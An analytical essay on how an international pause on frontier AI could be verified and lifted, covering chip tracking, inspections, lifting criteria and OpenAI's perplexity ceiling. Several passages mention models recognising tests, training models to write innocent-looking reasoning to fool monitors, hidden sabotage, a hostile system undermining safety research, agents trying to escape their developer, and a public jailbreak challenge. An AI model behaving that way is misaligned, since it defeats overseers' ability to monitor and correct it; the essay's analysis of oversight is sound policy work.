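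New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Three companies make the specialized memory they need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. *The Closing Window* (2026) rates tracking new chips as considerably easier than tracking those already sold, but warns that a new manufacturing method could one day spread production more widely.

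The existing stock of chips is less well documented. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Those chips may belong to small firms that publish nothing, but there are about ten times as many of them as Fithian's minimum for the Astra run. Fithian is less worried, because a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment will report it to the tax authorities to get the deduction. This is a good argument about businesses, but a government with a secret programme doesn't have to report its purchases to its own tax office.

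Satellites can find big undeclared sites without the host country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers can still find most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Such sites draw about ten megawatts. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings, and electricity records are of limited help because factories and cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of power around the clock.

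Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody could rule out that a country was hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They admit that their 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

A site of that size matters more the longer the pause lasts. If Astra's chips were no better than H100s, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need 40 to 60 months to repeat the run. If better methods halved the required compute every year, a site that started two years into the pause would need 10 to 15 months, and one that started after three years would need five to eight. Inspectors therefore have to look for smaller and smaller sites as the pause goes on, and eventually those sites will be too small for satellites to find.

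### Checking what the chips compute

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre operator records every job, inspectors verify the record, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run.

A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 95% of them, the remaining 3.6 million are equivalent to 5,000 chips running all month. That isn't enough for a frontier run, but 20 such data centres would leave the equivalent of 100,000 chips unverified. Developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, so inspectors would have to add up the unverified hours for a whole country.

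The methods for verifying those records vary a lot in readiness:

| Check | What it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off and watching that they stay off | Physical access | Usable now |
| Restricting the connections between groups of chips | Physical access and small changes to equipment | Probably close |
| Re-running a sample of the declared jobs | A data centre that both sides trust not to leak | Needs development |
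| Attaching a secure processor to each chip | A tamper-proof design and a retrofit | Under two years for one version, by a 2024 estimate |
| Recognising training from power use | Outside measurements | Doubtful if a government wants to deceive |

Restricting connections between chips is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to read code. A group of, say, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the building. The group could still answer users' questions, since text requires little data, but it couldn't efficiently join a big training run, in which chips constantly send one another large updates.

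The period given in the 2024 estimate for secure processors is almost over, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, still lists checks on chip use among those that need significant development. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would at least start the work before a pause is agreed. Scher and Thiergart say physical access can often make up for missing technology in the meantime.

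### Why research is harder to check than training

A frontier training run needs a huge number of chips, but developing a better algorithm often takes very few. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

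Some facts make a pause easier to enforce. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need a lot of chips to find out which ones work at scale. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. If their work became a crime, many would stop and investors would leave. Scher guesses informally that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

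Automation would undo part of this advantage. A secret project today needs both experts and chips, but once AI systems can do the research it will need only chips. Copies of a model are also harder to find than people. On the other hand, a government can monitor everything an AI system does without the objections it would face if it monitored scientists that closely.

Scher lists 28 ways of checking on research or discouraging it. Whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could be used now. Several employees from different departments could also sign statements that their organisation is obeying the rules, which is possible now too, though it wouldn't stop a determined cheat. AI systems could review a company's code and report only violations, without showing the code to a foreign inspector. Companies already use such tools to look for bugs, but nobody has solved how to prove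 to outsiders that the tool reviewed all the code and wasn't fooled.

His most promising idea for limiting the damage is to inspect the training code on all large clusters. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a small cluster, but it would want a large one to make full use of it. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method on a large cluster, they would know that somebody had been doing forbidden research. This works only while the secret sites are small, so it depends on the search for hidden chips.

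Inspectors could also test each country's models for improvements that its declared work can't explain. Researchers can't predict very well how much a given amount of training should improve a model, and some models recognise tests, so Scher treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

### Evaluators, inspectors and informants

An embedded evaluator can see much more than a satellite can. Under Amodei's proposal, a team from an outside group such as METR would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the company's training process as well as its finished models. Amodei's precedent is the bank supervisor who works alongside a bank's staff. Scher offers a closer precedent, the US nuclear regulator, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

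Evaluators could check things that no chip measurement would reveal, such as whether researchers were using a new model before its waiting period ended. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also restrict what they publish. METR's reviewers have seen evidence at Anthropic that they couldn't show to anyone else. The guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed METR's "monopoly on trust" and why embedded evaluators would need legislation to support them.

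The problem is bigger for a multilateral pause, because the Chinese government has no particular reason to trust an American nonprofit's report on an American company. Amodei's proposal also puts nobody inside DeepSeek to check on it.

Choussat and Khoja propose a "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies, with physical access to the buildings and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The inspectors could search the jobs that used the most compute for signs of forbidden research, or enforce limits on how long AI agents work unattended. Most AI companies already keep such records, so Choussat and Khoja argue that governments wouldn't need new technology.

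They are probably right that this would make it very hard to hide a big training run in a declared lab. But they seem too confident about the records, because METR and Redwood Research found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. If a company can miss what its own agents do, an inspector reading its logs will miss it too.

Informants matter most for projects that nobody has declared. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Countries could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Inspectors could interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants. That treaty also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which can't refuse. No country has ever used this right, so an AI treaty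 might do better with routine surprise visits, which wouldn't amount to accusations.

These methods rely on people who know about the secret and are unhappy about it. A project that employed 500 researchers would have many potential informants. If AI systems did most of the work, only a few people might know, all carefully chosen.

National intelligence agencies would also look for violations. From the 1970s, American and Soviet arms treaties allowed each side to watch the other with its own satellites and sensors, and prohibited interference with them. An AI agreement could include the same clause. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would be the most effective ways to find covert projects, but adds that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because its only notable physical traces are chips and data centres.

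### Would they find out in time?

Suppose that all of these checks together have a 10% chance each month of exposing a secret programme. Nobody has measured such a figure, so it is only an illustration. The programme has a 90% chance of surviving any one month, and the chance that the others find it within n months is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This gives 72% over 12 months and 47% over six. The same inspectors, working equally hard, are much less likely to succeed if they have half the time. In Gan's main example, the time a cheating follower needs to catch up does fall by about half in two years:

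| When the cheating starts | Time to catch up | Chance of discovery before then | Chance if the others need two months to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 72% | 65% |
| After one year | 8.6 months | 60% | 50% |
| After two years | 5.7 months | 45% | 33% |

If deterrence required a 50% chance of timely discovery, as in the earlier example, these inspections would deter cheating in the first year but not after two. With a two-month delay, they would be borderline after one year. To keep the original 72% chance after two years, the monthly chance of discovery would have to rise to about 20%. An agreement with a fixed inspection budget would therefore stop deterring cheating even though its inspections looked as strict as before. Gan describes a standard that requires discovery within a year. If a country began cheating at month 12 and the others found out ten months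 later, the inspectors would have met the standard, but the country would already have caught up.

Adding more kinds of checks helps if they fail for different reasons. Four independent checks, each with a 3% chance per month of catching a violation, would have a combined monthly chance of about 11%. But if one good security service could defeat all four in the same way, the combined chance could be as low as 3%.

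Sorting out false alarms also takes time. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above ten megawatts. If there are 1,000 and a monthly check wrongly flags 1% of them, inspectors will get ten false alarms every month, and a real violation would be one alarm among eleven. Working out which alarm is real could easily take up the two months in the table.

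### The hardwired pause

Holliday's ten-year chip plan, the "hardwired pause", relies less on watching what people do with chips. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere, including Fithian, published it in October 2026, and three of them summarised it in Mint. It has four steps:

1. Factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models.
2. Governments register nearly all the existing chips of that kind and verify that nobody is training with them.
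3. Factories make inference-only chips instead.
4. As the new chips arrive, governments phase out the old ones.

An inference-only chip restricts some of the operations that training needs. Manufacturers could also make it run only models that had passed a safety standard, or build one approved model's weights permanently into the circuits. Chips with built-in weights already exist, but they sell poorly because companies replace their best models often. A pause would make them more attractive. Some training-capable chips could remain in "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers would declare their work and do it in the open.

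The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause and need only to be sure that the other is pausing. It also assumes that a few governments can control the supply of chips. ASML's most advanced machines travel on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Third, the plan assumes that a violation would have to be enormous to matter. Someone might train a small model on one computer unnoticed, but to go well beyond Astra, a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else. Fithian adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

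The plan's great strength is that the time a cheat would need to catch up would largely stop shrinking, but China's own chip industry is harder to fit in. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. That is equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's recent B300 chips, and the top of that range is about the size of the Astra run. Foreign suppliers could slow Huawei down, but the pause would also need inspectors inside Chinese factories. Under the plan, too, someone would have to monitor chip factories strictly.

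Another question is whether inference-only chips could be adapted for training. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists chips that Qualcomm and Groq sell for inference, alongside chips from Google and Amazon that handle both training and inference. Those labels describe what a chip is good at, but a treaty would need a chip that even a government with excellent engineers couldn't use for training. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart counted inference-only chips among the technologies whose development had to begin early.

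The transition may be the most dangerous period. Until factories make enough new chips, companies would have to keep serving customers with the old ones, so inspectors would have to verify that millions of training-capable chips weren't being used for training. Fithian concedes that the tools for this are still in development. A pause also might not last without a thorough enough census of chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests that if governments control new production, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no new ones could go missing afterwards.

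Over a ten-year plan, better algorithms would also make the remaining hidden chips more useful. According to the paper, how long the plan could last depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient, but chip rules don't stop the research that improves efficiency. Approved models running on inference-only chips could even help with that research. Scher would allow only models that can't help, but notes that testers can't yet reliably rule out that ability.

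The authors admit that developers of the approved models might also become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. If manufacturers had built a model's weights into the chips, any flaw researchers discovered later would remain for as long as the chips were in use.

Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political willingness. Shares in Nvidia, AMD and Intel fell 3% to 6% in September on talk of a slowdown, and this plan would end production of the training chips that Nvidia sells. The authors also concede that leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience. They answer that the two countries would be in a repeated game, where the gain from cheating once may be smaller than the loss if the agreement collapses.

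### Can transparency make a country less safe?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove a country's compliance can also show others how to defeat it.

AI is a hard case for this argument because inspectors might learn how to build the systems they are meant to restrict. If Chinese inspectors could read OpenAI's code, its methods might spread faster, and China would need less time to catch up if the pause broke down. China would have its own worries, since a full list of its data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage them.

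Gan's game counts only the resources that monitoring uses and omits the danger of exposure to inspectors, but his numbers leave little room for it. In his main example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, and enough monitoring to sustain the agreement uses up about 0.86 of that at the start and 1.2 a year later. If exposure to inspectors took another 0.5 from each country, the agreement could still begin, but it would fail before the end of its first year. If exposure took 0.7, neither country would sign.

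Choussat and Khoja reply that inspectors would add little to the leaks already happening. Employees move between companies and discuss breakthroughs in company chat channels, and foreign intelligence services can bribe insiders or break into networks. This is a fair point about what a determined government can steal, but if everything leaked, Chinese models wouldn't still trail American ones by months. Companies are also trying to improve their security, so inspections would add more to the leakage in future than they would today.

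Like Favaro and Clark, Choussat and Khoja cite nuclear arms control, in which American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads for more than two decades. Those inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build one, but an inspector who reads an AI company's work logs learns its methods.

Engineers may be able to narrow the gap. A secure processor could report only whether a chip's use followed the rules. A data centre that both countries trusted could re-run a job without revealing it to either. Timing a chip's replies to servers could show its rough location and nothing else. Most of these tools need years of development, and both governments would have to trust whoever built them.

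Negotiators can also choose rules that need less intrusive inspections. Inspectors have to read people's work to enforce a ban on algorithm research, but they can enforce limits on connections between chips by checking the wiring. The hardwired pause would let them spend most of their time in chip factories, at least once the old chips were gone, though the secrets at risk would then be the chipmakers'.

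## What should end a pause?

The parties have to settle how a pause ends before they sign it. A government that expects large benefits from AI will hesitate to join an agreement with no visible end, especially if it suspects that a rival wants to hold it back permanently. But if the pause ends on a known date, developers can prepare for that date without breaking any rule, by building data centres, saving up untested ideas and hiring staff, and then race as soon as it ends. This lawful preparation is a bigger problem than late cheating. In Gan's model, a follower that starts cheating near the end has no time to catch up before the leader restarts.

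*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers stop when a model fails certain tests and resume once they reach certain safety thresholds. Those thresholds are hard to choose. Lifting the pause too early exposes everyone to the danger, and lifting it too late loses months of benefits and gives hidden projects more time. The earlier calculation for starting a pause also applies to ending one, but the parties would need a lower estimated chance of danger to resume than to stop, perhaps 5% rather than 10%. If they used 10% for both, an estimate that drifted between 9% and 11% would keep switching the pause on and off.

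### Four tests for a lifting criterion

In the most detailed study of the question, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke of ETH Zurich imagines that NATO's members and China cap the compute anyone may use to train a model, then raise the cap in steps as agreed conditions are met. He assumes they can't switch off a cheat's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. He also accepts that a cap alone wouldn't stop progress, because better data and methods would keep improving the models trained under it.

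He proposes four tests for a condition:

- Accuracy: it should come true only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies work hard to satisfy it on paper or someone else works to keep the pause going.
- Verifiability: every party should be able to tell that it has come true, from evidence they all trust.
- Sovereignty: governments should keep enough freedom to change their minds that they will sign and won't feel driven to cheat.
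- Precedent: something similar should have worked in an earlier treaty.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking depends on his assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when they accepted international inspections that had no precedent. He also assumes that they expect AI to raise economic growth substantially, which makes it more valuable to know when they can safely resume.

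Past treaties offer little guidance on when a pause should end. Finke surveyed nine arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets conditions under which the whole treaty ends. Some have an end date. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, ran for 15 years with a possible five-year extension. The treaties mostly describe how a single country may leave. None has a provision like "this treaty ends when nuclear weapons are no longer dangerous", which is roughly what an AI pause would need.

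He then grades seven types of condition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limits stay unless all parties agree to end them | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| One party withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
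| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later agreement on the conditions | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and also society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and job losses.

Finke doesn't add up the grades, but doing so shows how much the result depends on the ranking of the tests. If high is worth three points, medium two and low one, and all four tests count equally, the fixed time limit comes first. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times and verifiability twice, as his order roughly implies, preparedness comes first and the time limit falls to joint third. Governments that feared AI less than he assumes could reasonably weight the tests equally and choose a fixed time limit.

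Several of the grades are open to dispute. Finke gives preparedness a high grade for accuracy, although he says how to measure it is an open problem, so the grade seems to describe a measure that doesn't exist yet. He gives the absence of incidents a high grade for verifiability, although he says it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused an incident. For an agreement with no lifting condition, he rates precedent as low in the text but medium in the table. The grades are one researcher's judgement, and he presents them as qualitative.

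### Five years, then an agreement on the exit

Finke recommends the last type in the table, combined with a five-year time limit. During that time the parties would set up a new organisation to propose the lifting conditions, which must deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties can't agree on the conditions by the end of that period, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. He would also let a country withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances.

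Finke models the proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mainly committed countries to research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol specified which chemicals they had to limit. Finke reverses the order because AI is advancing much faster than ozone depletion did. The limits would apply from the first day, and the parties would work out later how to lift them. They would know more by then, including how the limits had affected safety research.

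This is a sensible answer to the fact that nobody can write good conditions today, but its default is a weakness. A government that expects to win a race could reject every set of conditions the organisation proposes and then refuse the extension, and the agreement would end after five years however dangerous AI still was. The scheme would then be no more accurate than a fixed time limit, which Finke grades low. He suggests letting a subset of the signatories approve the conditions, which would remove the others' veto, but Washington and Beijing would presumably both insist on being in the subset.

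If the limits instead stayed until everyone agreed to lift them, a government that benefits from the pause could keep it going forever. A default in between might work better. If the parties hadn't agreed after five years, the cap could double once a year until they did. A government that wanted to race would then gain little by stalling, and one that wanted a permanent ban couldn't get it by refusing to agree.

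### What evidence would count?

The new organisation would probably have to choose among criteria that people have already proposed. Finke discusses five main ones and doesn't think any would be enough by itself.

**Agreement among experts.** The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Finke imagines a council of experts that meets regularly and approves each relaxation of the pause. The parties could ask it for an overall judgement, such as whether the agreement still makes human extinction less likely over the next 25 years. (His wording would end the agreement if it made the risk much lower, which must be a slip, since that is when the agreement does the most good.) But a government might care more about unemployment than the council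 does, or be more willing to take risks.

The parties could instead ask the council whether researchers had solved particular problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. One candidate is provable safety. Researchers would extract the algorithm that a neural network has learned, write it as ordinary code, and attach a proof that the code obeys a safety rule. A computer could check the proof, so experts would mainly argue about whether the rule was right. However, Finke says many developers treat this approach as intractable.

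There is no consensus today. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, and Amodei's and Lifland's estimates of how long alignment will take differ by years. A government could also manipulate a consensus by choosing the experts. If a council of 20 needed 15 votes to lift the pause, any government that could appoint six loyal members could block it, while a company that employed many of the leading researchers would have plenty of influence toward lifting it.

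**Resistance to adversarial testing.** A developer passes this kind of test if people try to make its model do something harmful and fail. Finke's example is a 2025 test of constitutional classifiers, which filter what goes into and comes out of a model. The researchers paid people to look for a single method that would get harmful answers to ten test questions. In about 3,000 hours, nobody found one that worked on all ten, though testers often got harmful answers to some. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days.

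Even if testers work for 3,000 hours without finding a complete break, the true rate could be as high as one per 1,000 hours, at the usual 95% confidence. A popular model would get 1,000 hours of use in minutes, although most users aren't trying to break it.

The number of testing hours can also decide the result. If determined testers find a break once every 10,000 hours on average, the model has a 74% chance of passing a 3,000-hour test and a 5% chance of passing a 30,000-hour test. A government that wanted the pause to continue could demand more testing until the model failed, and a developer could push for less. The parties would therefore have to fix the hours, the questions and the testers' pay before anyone had a model to test.

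A developer could also pass the test with a model that refuses almost everything, so Finke's version requires a minimum level of capability too. The test covers only misuse. A model can resist every user who asks for a weapon and still try to escape from its developer, as OpenAI's agents did without any user asking them to.

**Interpretability.** Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. One approach is to list all the concepts, or "features", that a model uses and find out when each one appears. If a complete list accounted for the model's outputs, people could look for dangerous behaviour directly, without needing a test to provoke it. This would work better than more testing for models that recognise when they are being tested.

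Finke says that researchers have not agreed on a version of this precise enough to serve as a condition. Someone would have to decide how complete an explanation must be, and small gaps could be important. Suppose an explanation covers 99.9% of a model's answers, and the model sabotages its work once in every 10,000 answers. All the sabotage could be in the unexplained part. A developer could also give vague labels to features it didn't understand, or train the model until its internals looked harmless to the tool the inspectors used. The inspectors could make this harder by keeping some of their tools secret.

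**A period without incidents** is the easiest criterion to explain to the public. People would keep using today's models during the pause, so a year without serious accidents would be weak evidence that developers had learned to manage those models. One database lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. If every incident counted, the pause would never end, so the parties would have to agree on which are serious.

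Luck could also satisfy the criterion. If serious incidents happen twice a year on average, any particular six months has a 37% chance of being quiet, and a five-year pause is almost certain to include a quiet six months somewhere. A government that wanted the pause to end could wait for one, and companies could help by not looking hard for incidents. A government that wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident, the manipulation that worries Finke most. A more serious problem is that the incidents would involve existing models, so a quiet period would be weak evidence about the safety of a much more capable successor.

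**A single monitored project.** The draft treaty would also require a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution. If only one project could work at the frontier, its managers could slow down without losing to a rival, while everyone else would remain under the limits. Governments could easily see whether the project existed but would find it much harder to agree that it was cautious. The project would also still need its own rules for stopping and starting.

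Each government could join the project while keeping its best researchers at home, or use its seat mainly to learn the others' methods. If lifting the pause required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the pause by staying out. Finke thinks such a project might need more cooperation than governments have ever managed, and could become powerful compared with any one of its members. If so, requiring the project before the pause can be lifted is close to having no lifting condition.

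Finke also mentions a more modest requirement, that each government submit a plan for handling advanced AI, including the loss of jobs. The Paris Agreement is a discouraging precedent. Countries were due to submit new climate plans in February 2025, but by that September only 57 of 194 parties had done so.

Adversarial testing is the only one of the five main criteria that anyone could run now in roughly its final form. It may justify a small relaxation of the limits, when a mistake would be easier to correct, but it may be a poor basis for lifting them all at once.

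### OpenAI's rising ceiling

In OpenAI's 30 November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Each limit would include the criterion for lifting it. Developers could work up to the first limit, but they would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before continuing to the next. Altman and Brockman would raise the limits as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

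The first proposed criterion is monitorability, meaning how well people can see what a model is doing and why. Companies now rely heavily on monitors, other AI systems that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and look for signs of trouble. Inspectors could test the monitors by secretly prompting a model to sabotage some of its tasks and counting how often they noticed. A developer could cheat by training the model to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it was doing, so inspectors would need to know how the company had trained it.

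OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had explained how the company would measure capability eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, which is usually a word or part of one. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of pᵢ at each of N places in the text, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

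Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. The table gives each score and the typical probability it implies, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
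| An OpenAI model tested on open maths problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects more "transformative" abilities in the last range but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to pass some score until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read models' reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't name the first limit or a date.

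Perplexity has advantages as a measure. OpenAI has tracked it across many generations of models, whereas ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. A developer also knows the score as soon as pretraining ends, before training the model for particular jobs.

But Pachocki admits that perplexity ignores progress made outside pretraining, including the reasoning methods that have made models far more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored better than either. So a ceiling set just past GPT-4's score would probably have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the much more capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, and this evidence suggests that any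 limit would have to rely heavily on them.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens and scores 0.95. The second model predicted the passage better despite its higher score, because its total over the passage is 190 and the first model's is 200. Dividing the total by the number of bytes would remove this problem, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested a measure of that kind. Microsoft has also run one of its own models on OpenAI's test text, with permission, and got 0.819, which was a fair comparison because the two companies divide text in the same way.

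The scores also depend on the choice of text. OpenAI's come from its own internal code, and Pachocki notes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on. A developer could stay under the ceiling by pretraining a model on very little code, so that it scored badly, and teaching it to program afterwards. The parties would need a varied set of texts that no developer had seen, and someone they all trusted to keep it.

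The last weakness Pachocki admits is that nobody knows the best possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that score, small improvements will correspond to larger jumps in ability, so evenly spaced ceilings would allow bigger and bigger jumps. OpenAI also does not explain how to convert a score into a measure of how far a model's abilities exceed people's, which its first principle is supposed to limit.

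The ceiling also affects the leader and its followers differently. If developers have to meet the safety criterion individually, those with the best safety teams can move on first and pull ahead. While developers at the ceiling wait, those below it can keep working. Chinese developers trail by about seven months, so if American companies took a year to develop better monitors, the Chinese companies could reach the ceiling and erase most of the American lead. Pachocki expects models to become harder to audit as they approach his 0.68 to 0.70 range, so a long wait at the first ceiling is quite possible. A leader might accept this risk to its lead for the sake of safety, but it should know about the risk before signing.

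UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. So far, the plan explains what a staged agreement might measure better than it explains how one would work.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, has a much more detailed plan, in which the world scales up AI under supervision, stops for several years and then continues. It tells the plan as a story but presents it as a recommendation. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, just before AI research would have become fully automated.

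A Japanese summary, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, sets out the phases. The United States and China first stop training new models but keep using the ones they have. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development, and all research is done in the open. From 2030 to 2035 the consortium lets AI improve gradually, up to the level of top human experts. It keeps that limit until 2040 while researchers learn to train honest, altruistic AI systems and to verify the result. Then it relaxes the rules, and AI systems help to check each new generation on the way to superintelligence.

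Plan A would end the pause when safety is confirmed, not on a fixed date. In the story, researchers achieve this in 2040. The criterion has to be very reliable because, after the restart, the plan also allows people to hand control of infrastructure and armies to AI systems. Unlike a company withdrawing a faulty model, a government might not be able to take back control of its army.

If a pause begins when AI reaches the level of top experts, safety researchers will have far better AI assistants than if it began today, and they can study systems closer to the dangerous kind. This partly answers Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter, that the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. The risk is that someone misjudges how far it is safe to go. A secretly hostile expert-level system could undermine the safety research it was helping with.

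The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with several alternatives, including Plan S, a long or permanent stop. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, Plan S has two main problems: the pause will almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, after which the race resumes in possibly worse conditions, and no pause can stop every secret project, so the risk grows with time.

The first problem applies to Plan A too, since it needs the deal to survive from 2029 to 2040. Suppose an agreement has an 8% chance of collapsing each year. It then has about a one-in-three chance of collapsing within five years and a 57% chance within ten. Even with a modest annual risk of collapse, a long pause is likely to end before its lifting criterion is met. In the main example of Gan's model, cooperation can be sustained for less than 19 months. The parties therefore need to consider how dangerous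 an unplanned ending would be.

### What builds up during a pause

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, makes this objection most clearly. It compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills up with flammable buildings. Plan A limits software while the world's stock of compute keeps growing, about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, developers could use all of that compute to automate AI research.

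Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes such a runaway process about five times faster. Gan assumes a weaker effect, in which research speed grows with the square root of compute. The table applies both assumptions to a process that would have taken a year with 2030's compute.

| If the deal collapses in | Compute, compared with 2030 | Length, by Forethought's estimate | Length, by Gan's assumption |
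|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 37 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days |

Both columns are guesses about a process that nobody has observed, and physical limits might prevent it from happening within hours. But even the slower column would give governments only days or weeks to respond. That prospect could make the pause unstable, because a country that feared a rival might gain superintelligence within a week would be tempted to move first.

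Unused methods also build up. Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms if they publish them, and the consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who cheated could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once. Each year, more companies and countries would also have enough compute to cheat.

Plan A would deter the United States and China from cheating by putting each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States.

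Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could join the race and keep them. ITmedia reports that in the story AI and robots do about 85% of the work by 2035, so destroying the machines would also destroy most of the economy. Forethought suggests that very reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without human approval. That would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could then destroy the economy.

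How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. If uncontrolled AI is almost certain to kill everyone anyway, a faster collapse can't make things much worse. If the risk is about 10% and a shortage of compute would prevent a runaway process, the stockpile could create a new danger. Forethought is sympathetic to the plan overall.

Forethought's alternative is to stop building chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. Less hardware would then build up, so AI would advance more slowly if the pause collapsed. But more capable AI would have to come from better methods on the same hardware, which might include models that reason in an internal form people can't read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought isn't sure which option is safer, but it would start by letting software improve because that choice is easier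 to reverse. Governments can build data centres later, whereas few would agree to demolish trillions of dollars' worth. This seems right, and it is also an argument for the hardwired pause, which would limit hardware from the start.

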